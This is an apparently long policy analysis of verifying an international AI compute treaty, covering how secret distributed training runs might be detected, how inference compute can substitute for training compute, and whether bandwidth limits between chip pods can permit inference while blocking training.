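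**Whistleblowers.** Every additional site needs people to install and repair the hardware, and any of them might talk. Rahman suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that passed the US Senate in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. He rates such programs as weak against states because a foreign program has trouble reaching and protecting insiders.

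In its April 2026 post on catching split runs, MIRI argues that a secret network would need "tens of thousands of nodes", with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would surely report it. The networks in Rahman's later table range from 4,706 nodes down to two, which a couple of trusted engineers could maintain.

**Challenge inspections** are short-notice visits to places that another party finds suspicious. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, 18 a year from 2011 to 2022, as a precedent. Finding one site can expose the rest, because its equipment may contain evidence of what it was connected to. Newer training methods can continue when a site drops out, so he recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites.

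The hardest part of an inspection is finding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and a 16-chip site is smaller than any of those. With a few dozen visits a year, inspectors would almost never find such a site by chance. They would need a tip from an informant, an intelligence agency or a bank.

**Financial intelligence.** Rahman treats financial intelligence as part of ordinary intelligence work and does not rate it separately. Authorities could audit organizations that seem to be splitting up their chip purchases to avoid notice. He thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when a private company in a market economy makes them. That is reasonable for the 625-site run, but not for a $1.6 million purchase, which is unremarkable for a mid-size company, or for a government that pays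 from a secret budget.

MIRI's original draft limited only the speed of an exempt cluster. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site under the speed limit of 16 H100s could have 4,000 gigabytes or more, three times the memory of 16 H100s. With more memory, a site can hold a larger model, and the evader avoids much of the quality loss. MIRI has therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary workstations and single servers stay well below it.

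Rahman estimates that the new limit reduces the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Evaders would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's post also gives the fivefold increase in sites, but says the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of training "frontier-scale" models in secret. The post doesn't define "frontier-scale", so the two cost figures may refer to runs of different sizes. The fivefold increase and the 50% can't apply to the same run either, because a site that complies with the memory limit costs only about a tenth less in Rahman's table than one that doesn't. Five times as many sites would therefore cost more than four times as much.

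Either way, the limit affects only the middle of the table. The cheapest setups for 10^24 and 10^26 already use sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the amendment adds nothing to their cost and doesn't make the two-site run any harder.

**Bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring.** Slow internet connections would hurt an evader badly. In the simulation, the hardware for a 10^25 run costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. But a government that wanted to enforce such a cap would have to slow down everybody. The average American connection has a download speed of 310 Mbit/s and an upload speed of 57. There are too many customers to check for exceptions, and anyone who can afford a site full of AI chips can afford a better connection. Rahman considers the burden on the public extreme. (Limits on the links between chips inside registered data centers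 are a different proposal, which leaves home users alone.)

Monitoring internet traffic would be less intrusive but also less effective. Nearly all traffic is encrypted, so a monitor sees only how much data goes where. Rahman estimates that a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with under 40 Mbit/s of traffic, which an ordinary household connection can carry. He also expects that an operator could avoid a recognizable traffic pattern. He calls for more research but thinks evaders have the advantage.

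### Many sites and few sites

Splitting a run makes every site harder to notice but creates more sites to notice. Suppose that each site independently has a 0.1% chance of exposure during the run, through an informant, a suspicious landlord or an unlucky inspection. With n sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The 0.1% is only an illustration, so the last column gives the chance of detection per site that would be needed for a 50% chance of catching the evader.

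| Run (FLOP) | Sites | Chance of exposure at 0.1% per site | Chance per site needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 3% | 2% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 46% | 0.11% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 99% | 0.015% |

If these numbers are roughly right, an evader would be very unlikely to keep thousands of sites hidden but very likely to succeed with two. Small violations would therefore be the hardest to detect, and MIRI's draft treaty prohibits them too.

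The calculation treats sites as independent, but the same people plan the run, pay for it and collect the model. If this core team has a 20% chance of being caught, the odds of catching an evader with two sites rise from 0.2% to about 20%. Good intelligence on a few hundred capable engineers might therefore be more useful than any search for buildings.

A government that has decided to break the treaty doesn't have to stop at 16 chips per site. The exemption only matters to operators who might have to answer to an inspector. A state that expects no inspection is limited only by what others can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to detect. The 75,000 chips of the largest run would fill 75 sites of 1,000. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one would be exposed would drop from 99% with 16-chip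 sites to 7%. A larger site has more staff and a larger electricity bill, so its own risk would be higher, and inspectors who got inside would immediately have proof of a violation. Still, the argument that a big run needs too many sites to stay secret is much stronger against a company than against a state.

If a treaty can't prevent small violations, how much that matters depends on what someone can do with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling there, slightly below the compute used to train strong openly released models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate they cite, a developer could match R1 with a run at the ceiling after about 15 months. If a treaty slowed the improvement to the 50% a year that Rahman assumes, matching R1 would take about three and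 a half years.

An evader gains nothing by only matching those models, because their parameters are public and the draft agreement lets people keep using existing models. A secret run at this scale becomes dangerous only if it goes beyond what everyone already has, which an evader might achieve with better algorithms or by training a published model further. One exempt site can break the draft's limit on post-training within months, so the evader would not need a second site that could be discovered.

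The problem is smaller for treaties with higher limits. Of the four complete proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's has the lowest limit. Another forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, and two forbid them only above 10^27, ten times the largest run in Rahman's table. A secret run of that size would be far more likely to leave traces. But higher limits would also let developers legally train much more capable models, which would make safety researchers' job harder.

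### Renting the chips

An evader can also rent chips in the cloud and split the run among several accounts or companies, a practice Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could catch this with information they mostly already have.

A developer could try to hide a training run by running the pieces one after another, running them in parallel, or disguising training as some other kind of work. One proposed method for detecting this has two stages. A cloud company first flags every job that could be training, based on its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. The criteria are deliberately broad, so that false alarms are more common than misses. Software then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, counting together jobs that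 run in sequence and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total passes a threshold, someone investigates.

Running the pieces in sequence doesn't help the evader, since the customer uses as many operations per second as in one long job. Pieces run in parallel can be detected because they exchange updates. Seferis and Fist say that a training job normally doesn't need to send data to the outside world, so this traffic would be detectable even if communication were cut a thousandfold. They acknowledge that the method fails when the pieces can train with almost no contact.

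That case is closer now than when Seferis and Fist did their analysis, which cites experiments with four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since shown that a much larger model can be trained across nodes that each upload about 2 gigabytes roughly every 20 minutes. Each node therefore uploads about 140 gigabytes a day. A cloud company can certainly measure that, but plenty of legitimate customers move as much data. Seferis and Fist also hope to recognize the updates by their regular timing, but Kryś and colleagues doubt that the timing has to be regular.

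The method also depends on assumptions that suit large runs better than small ones. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, that these companies know their customers, and that they share reports with each other or with a regulator. They would set the limit on operations per second so low that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than about three years. That limit is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s at 40% of their rated speed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 27 for a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Hundreds of small hosting companies could supply 27 chips, and many harmless customers rent that many, so the false alarms would no longer be easy to check.

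Seferis and Fist think delaying an evader by three years is enough, because the state of the art will have advanced by then. This makes sense for a regulator in today's market. But under a treaty that holds back the state of the art, a model that took three years to train in secret might still be ahead of the legal ones.

The legal basis is also incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes RASA, a bill in the US Congress that would extend export controls to remote access. If it passed and the Commerce Department issued rules, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were not restricted, or had a license. That would help identify customers, but it wouldn't help compare their jobs across companies.

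### Borrowing the chips

Volunteer networks are another source of compute, though hardly a secret one. Epoch AI estimates how large they could become by looking at comparable projects. At its peak, Folding@home, the protein-simulation project that Ball thought a poor model for AI training, performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that adds up to

2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

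This is roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is a more extreme comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these two examples, Epoch AI infers that today's largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as now. The range is wide because Folding@home's volunteers donated spare time on machines they already had, while Bitcoin miners bought machines because mining pays. Nobody has yet shown that contributing to a shared model pays comparably well.

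Epoch concludes that volunteer networks limit the scale of models that regulation can control, at least if enforcement depends on finding large data centers. Even the lower estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is a problem for a treaty, since it is 20 times MIRI's ceiling. But governments could prosecute the organizers of a public project like this and take down its software. Treaty members would also have collected most of the AI chips, leaving volunteers with gaming computers. The schemes for tracking AI chips mostly leave these computers out, but they make a slower and more awkward network.

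### What would settle the question

The most useful thing to find out is what share of existing chips governments can locate, which nobody has tried to measure. The figure of a million unaccounted-for chips comes from outside researchers who used public sources and had no power to demand answers. A few governments could run a trial without a treaty by choosing one generation of chips, collecting the maker's sales records, and tracing every chip to its current rack. If they could account for 99.9%, about 20,000 chips would be missing worldwide. That would rule out Rahman's largest run and make the 625-site run difficult, but leave enough chips for hundreds of two-site runs. If they could account for only 95%, treaty negotiators would have to assume that a determined state could build any run in the table.

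Such a trial would mostly find chips that their owners have carelessly lost track of, because those are easier to find than chips that somebody is hiding. To test whether investigators can find hidden chips, governments could run an exercise in which one team sets up a few small sites, with permission, and another team with real investigative powers looks for them. The result would replace the invented 0.1% in the exposure calculation with a measured number. The exercise would also show whether investigators find sites through buildings, purchases or people, a question on which the literature so far contains only opinions.

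No plausible result would be reassuring about the smallest runs, because 32 chips will always be easy to lose track of. Whether a model that could be trained in two hidden rooms would be dangerous depends partly on how much its owner can improve its performance after training.

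## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A cap on training compute limits what people can do with AI only if they can't make up for it by using more compute when they run the model. Ansari suggests that they can. In his example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many times. These figures illustrate a possibility and are not measurements. How close the real saving comes to this depends on the task, and above all on whether someone can easily check the answers.

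### Three ways to spend more

**Longer reasoning.** Writing out intermediate steps lets a model notice mistakes and change its approach, but developers have to train it to do this well. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without this training would have needed ten times the training compute to match one with it.

**Repeated sampling with selection.** The model attempts the same problem many times, and a person or a program picks the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

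1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and five hundred have a 99% chance. But a checker still has to pick out the correct answers. Suppose it accepts all of them and also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones would pass, so an accepted answer would be right only about half the time. Making a million attempts would not change that proportion. If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000, accepted answers would be right about 99% of the time.

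**Many agents.** Several copies of a model divide a long task, use software tools and pass on their results. A chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 37% of the time. If the system can recognize a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, the success rate rises to 99% for about 1% more computation. The extra computation doesn't help if the system can't recognize failures.

Dangerous tasks differ a lot in how easily someone can check the results. An attacker can check an attack on a computer system by running it on a test machine, but checking a chemical weapon design takes laboratory work. To find out whether a new AI training method is better, researchers have to train models with it, which takes the compute that a treaty would limit.

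### The exchange rate in 2023

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a study for Epoch AI, is the usual source for estimates of the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. They estimated how much training compute a developer could save with various methods while keeping performance the same. The table gives the largest trades they found for three methods.

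| Method | Training compute saved | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Their rule of thumb for most language tasks is that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. They exclude tasks that depend on specific facts, since more inference can't supply a fact the model never learned. For tasks with several reasoning steps, two to three orders of magnitude of inference can replace about two of training. They expect more only where solutions are easy to check, with five or six orders replacing three or four. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, though they mention hacking and chip design as other possibilities.

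Easy checks let inference compute replace much more training compute, but they don't improve the exchange rate. In the table, replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes two orders of magnitude more inference compute when checks are easy and about one and a half when they are hard.

The evidence for the largest trades of inference compute for training compute is weak. It comes mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, and Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, performance leveled off even when any correct attempt counted as a success. They also had too little data to measure how chains of reasoning scale. Their figures are a useful starting point, but they describe an earlier kind of model, from more than a year before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

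### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis

Ruiloba Portilla used public test results from the company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute in an August 2026 analysis for a MIRI fellowship. He looked at four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. He did this separately for models with different amounts of training compute to see the effect of training.

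On GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. These totals are for the whole benchmark. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own token counts give

log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.16

This is a 14-fold increase, not the 25-fold increase stated in the post. A 25-fold increase is about 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would nearly match Ord's rule of thumb that one order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training (1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71). With the 14-fold increase, it is worth about 0.86, so inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the post claims.

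It may be even better, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and training data equally, ten times the training compute gives a model with 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model would then use 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. This conversion is rough, since the models in the sample have different designs, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that token counts are an imprecise measure of compute.

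The comparison may also overstate the effect of inference compute. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 111,300 tokens is at most about 560 per question, which leaves little room for reasoning. The smaller models used up to 8,100. The comparison is therefore probably between large models that answered fairly directly and small ones trained to reason. If so, some of the small models' gain came from better training.

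**Plateaus.** In every half-year period, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance requires both training and inference compute, and that training thresholds remain useful. However, the number of tokens models can use before reaching a plateau has generally grown.

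The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look, because each curve joins the scores of different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. A model that gives long answers and scores poorly would bend the curve down even if every model kept improving with a larger budget. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%. Ord's counterexample is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model and kept improving on a test of abstract puzzles, though not all of that improvement came from inference because o3 was also a different model.

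Ruiloba Portilla notes that his analysis also leaves out repeated sampling. Villalobos and Atkinson found that inference compute could replace the most training compute with this method, so the plateaus he found may apply only to single attempts.

His comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids some of these problems, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The smaller model took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, and the larger took about 4.9 × 10^24, which is above it. They use similar numbers of parameters for each token, 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion.

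The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks.

Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on hard, long tasks, although he concludes the opposite. If the larger model's lead grows as both models use more inference compute, the smaller one can't catch up by using more, and training and inference compute complement each other. That would be good for a treaty, because the most worrying tasks are hard ones. But the evidence comes from only two models, and each slope is based on only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

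### From 10^24 to 10^26

Ansari's example can be quantified if the exchange rates hold over two orders of magnitude. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and one trained with 10^26 has about 913 billion. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. Suppose the larger model answers a question in 1,000 tokens.

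The last column of the table shows how many such questions 16 H100s could answer in a day at 10% of their rated speed. The 10% figure is within the 5% to 20% range that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. The calculation leaves out memory limits and the extra compute needed to process very long texts.

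| Model and exchange rate | Tokens per task | FLOP per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, ordinary answer | 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 75,000 |
| 10^24, Ruiloba Portilla's rate, corrected (1.16) | 207,000 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 3,600 |
| 10^24, Ruiloba Portilla's rate as stated (1.4) | 631,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,200 |
| 10^24, Villalobos and Atkinson, low | 1 million | 1.8 × 10^17 | 750 |
| 10^24, Villalobos and Atkinson, high | 10 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 75 |

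Villalobos and Atkinson measure inference in FLOP, so their two rows apply when a task takes 100 or 1,000 times as many FLOP as it would on the larger model.

The same chips can do between a twentieth and a thousandth as many tasks with the smaller model as with the larger one. An exempt cluster could still produce dozens or thousands of very good answers a day. But chips that could run a million copies of the larger model could do the work of only 1,000 to 48,000 of those copies by running the smaller model, which would hold back anyone trying to automate AI research.

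A large enough stock of chips makes up for this. A state that kept a million H100s for ordinary AI services could perform between 5 million and 226 million of these compute-intensive tasks a day. Developers are also running more work on each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

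An exchange rate between training and inference compute applies only to performance that both models can reach, so the calculation could be irrelevant if the smaller model plateaus. If it levels off at 80% on a test where the larger model scores 90%, no number of tokens will close the gap. Ruiloba Portilla measured the trade-off across one order of magnitude, not two. Epoch AI says in a later analysis that the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

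For most tasks, the claim that inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute is well supported. Two orders is plausible, and Ord's example of three is doubtful unless the answers are easy to check. Treaty drafters should assume that a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP permits roughly the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model at low volume. If they consider that too dangerous, they would need a lower ceiling, which would be harder to verify.

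### When inference produces training data

In Ord's first case, the user pays for the extra inference on every task. In his second case, the amplification-and-distillation loop, developers train a new model in each round to give directly the answers that the last one reached with extra inference. This case is potentially more serious, because developers pay for the inference once, during training, and every later user benefits.

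Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program:

1. The program started with random parameters. For any position, it estimated how good each move was and who would win.
2. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, they used these estimates thousands of times to search through possible continuations.
3. DeepMind trained the program to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games.
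4. The improved program played the next 25,000 games.

After 72 hours of training, the program won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or roughly 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Under the Elo formula, the gap between the two ratings means the program with search would be favored over the program without it by about 200,000 to 1. Even after this training, most of the program's advantage over humans came from search during inference.

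Go is ideal for this loop because its rules determine the winner without error and with almost no compute. Of the things language models write, proofs and computer programs come closest to this ideal. For an essay or a business plan, another model has to judge the quality, and its mistakes end up in the training data. If a checker accepts as many wrong answers as right ones, half the examples for the next model will be wrong. Ord also warns that the new models might stop improving after a few rounds, or that each round might need a larger model or take too long.

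### What falling costs can show

The loop needs a lot of inference, so it becomes easier as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a fixed level of capability fell by a median of 73-fold per year. The estimate is very unstable, as a weighted average gives 32,000-fold, which drops to 27-fold when one outlying capability level is left out.

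Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold per year. In one example, a model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December a newer model needed only about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

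Either rate would make synthetic training data much cheaper, but the falling cost is poor evidence that anyone has made the loop work, because companies want cheap inference anyway to serve millions of customers. Ruiloba Portilla also reports that developers train ever smaller models on ever more text than the standard recipe recommends, but this is poor evidence for the same reason. He calls the evidence circumstantial. Much of the decline in cost also depends on newly trained models, so a treaty that stopped most training would slow the decline.

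Developers train small models on the written reasoning of larger ones. That is one step of the loop, but it only brings the small model closer to the larger one in ability. For the loop to work, each new model has to surpass the last, many times in a row. An outsider can't tell from a finished model how many rounds produced it or how much of its training data came from other models. A sudden improvement might come from the loop, from better human data or from more reinforcement learning.

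### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Reinforcement learning resembles the loop because the model learns from its own successful rollouts. Its share of training compute has grown quickly. The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a secondhand account that cites Cursor's launch graphic, reports that further training and reinforcement learning made up about 85% of total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May. That would be almost six times as much as all the training before it.

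Cursor builds on other companies' models and specializes in programming, where tests can check the results, so its share may be unusually high. xAI, which develops general models, reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4 in 2025. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, claims that OpenAI improved its models for 18 months solely by post-training the same pretrained model.

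Pretraining still matters. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when the underlying model made fewer errors in pretraining. But someone evading a treaty could start with a good pretrained model that others have published, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning achieves per FLOP. Ord estimated from OpenAI's o1 charts that reinforcement learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. Epoch agrees that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But reinforcement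 learning can also teach a model tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference. A limit on post-training therefore helps prevent a rise in the level at which more inference stops improving performance.

### Whether rollouts count toward the limit

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft agreement sets a numerical limit on post-training. In that draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. They don't specify in their definitions whether the operations used to generate rollouts count toward the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The EU AI Act counts inference during training, and a treaty could do the same.

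The difference can be large. If a model has N parameters, generates R tokens and trains on T of them, the total is

C = 6NT + 2NR

Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token. If only the training updates counted, a developer could train it on about 520 billion tokens before reaching 10^23 FLOP. If rollouts counted too, the limit would be about 120 billion tokens if the developer kept one generated token in ten, and about 15 billion if it kept one in a hundred. Counting rollouts therefore most affects training that uses a lot of inference, which is the kind that worries Ord.

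An exempt cluster of 16 H100s could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months at 40% of its rated speed. At the 5% to 20% that Epoch assumes for reinforcement learning, it would need one to four years. The limit would therefore take longer to break with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Counting rollouts would still leave several gaps. A developer could generate the data before the official run began, or use text written by someone else's model. It could also train on records of ordinary use months later. The draft's definitions also apply the limit to each run separately, so the treaty would have to specify that successive rounds of training on the same model count toward one total. And a limit on individual runs does not cover most of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and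 development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The draft's list of approved training methods might also help. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list, so inspectors could refuse to approve repeated distillation, however the operations are counted. They would still need to know where the training data came from, which depends on whether they can monitor inference. These rules also don't cover Ord's first case, because a user who lets a legal model reason for longer isn't training anything.

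### Testing the limits directly

To find out whether training compute still limits capability, researchers could train several models in the same way, using different amounts of compute from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, and test each one with increasing amounts of inference compute. The models should use the same tools, and the tests should include both tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks whose answers are not. Researchers should measure inference in FLOP, including repeated sampling. If each smaller model leveled off below the next larger one, a cap on training compute would also cap capability. If the smaller models kept catching up, the cap would only increase the inference compute needed to reach the same capability.

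A first version would take little compute, because OpenAI has published the parameters of both gpt-oss models. If gpt-oss-20b made 10,000 attempts at each of 200 problems and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would use about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 17 days on one H100 at 10% of its rated speed. Comparing the result with gpt-oss-120b's scores would show whether repeated sampling can make a model below MIRI's ceiling match one above it.

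To test Ord's second case, researchers could take a small open model through ten rounds of the loop and, after each round, measure how well the new model performs without extra inference. Large developers may already have such results, and a treaty could require them to report how much compute they used to generate training data and how much each round improved the model. If the gains stopped after two or three rounds, the loop would be one more way to make training somewhat more efficient. If they continued, even on tasks whose answers are hard to check, a treaty could not hold down capability without also limiting inference.

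## Whether bandwidth limits can allow inference and stop training

A treaty that stops training would probably let people keep using the models they already have. The same chips can do both jobs, so inspectors need a way to leave data centers running while preventing training. One proposal is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. The text they send each other during inference is tiny compared with the gradients they send during training, which are as large as the model. A limit set between the two should allow inference and block training.

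Such limits would apply only to chips in registered data centers, unlike the caps on public internet connections that Rahman rejected as an extreme burden. They would not restrict chips that inspectors don't know about.

### How far apart text and gradients are

A model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The time to send the gradient once is its size divided by the speed of the link.

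The comparable figure for text can be estimated from Google, which processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025 and had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents late that year. That is 185 million tokens per second, or about 6,200 per second for every 100 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the computing capacity of one modern server rack. At four bytes per token, the rack's text takes up 25 kilobytes per second (KB/s). A rack used only for inference would carry more, because Google's average includes chips used for other work.

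| Speed of the link | Time to send a 200 GB gradient | Share of the link that 25 KB/s of text uses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 64 seconds | 0.0008% |
| 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) | 3 minutes | 0.0025% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 0.2% |
| 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) | 19 days | 20% |
| 100 KB/s | 23 days | 25% |

At 100 KB/s, a thousand exchanges would take more than 60 years, and ordinary training needs far more than a thousand. The rack could still serve its users with a quarter of that bandwidth.

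Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a more careful estimate using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model with 405 billion parameters. They divide a data center into "pods" of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Each step of Meta's training run took about 6.2 seconds. To exchange full gradients at that pace, a pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s. For inference, they assume the pod spends all its time processing prompts, which is much faster than generating answers. At that rate, it takes in about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

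They suggest a limit of 1 Mbit/s in each direction as an illustration, and say that a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers. Ansari writes that the literature contains no quantitative analysis of the right threshold. That overlooks the 1 Mbit/s estimate, but nobody seems to have published a more thorough one.

### Which versions need new chips

The idea of building the limit into the hardware comes from a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, who call their design a "fixed set". The manufacturer assigns each chip to a pod. Chips communicate at full speed inside the pod and only slowly with anything outside it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an "adjustable cap", in which each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identities of other chips before exchanging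 data. A regulator could raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect, depending on what their owner was allowed to do.

An adjustable cap would be more flexible, but attackers might find a way to raise it. A fixed set makes repairs difficult. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days, so its owner would need a secure way to replace parts. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

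Both designs probably require new chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to approved partners. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to a server's main processor, but its fast links to other AI chips would probably need their own encryption hardware. Ansari considers limits inside chips speculative but external limits on cluster size achievable in the near term.

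Scher and Thiergart describe an external version that would work with existing chips. Inspectors would install network equipment between pods, with a physical switch to select one of two speeds, such as 1 Mbit/s and 400 Gbit/s. Cameras and occasional visits would show how the switch was set and whether anyone had added cables. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than two years to develop. Inspectors would not need to see the owner's code, data or model, which makes the plan easier for rival states to accept.

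Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at the slow setting of 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But at 400 Gbit/s, a 200 GB gradient takes only four seconds to send. The parties would have to control what the owner transfers while the fast setting is on, and they could not see this by watching the switch. Images, audio and video are also a problem because they take far more data than text, so data centers might have to confine them to a few pods under closer supervision.

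A third option is a chip that can run models but is badly suited to training them. Some companies already sell chips designed for inference, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would stop a skilled state from training models on them. New designs would take at least two years to develop and test, and replacing the chips already in use would take further time.

### The size of a pod

A bandwidth limit between pods does not restrict training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed performs about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second. By itself, it would reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days, 10^24 in seven and a half months and 10^25 in more than six years.

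These pods would be small enough to enforce a treaty that banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, but not the lower ceilings in MIRI's draft. To enforce that draft with a bandwidth limit, the parties would need much smaller pods or some other check on what each pod was doing. Smaller pods make inference on large models less efficient. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

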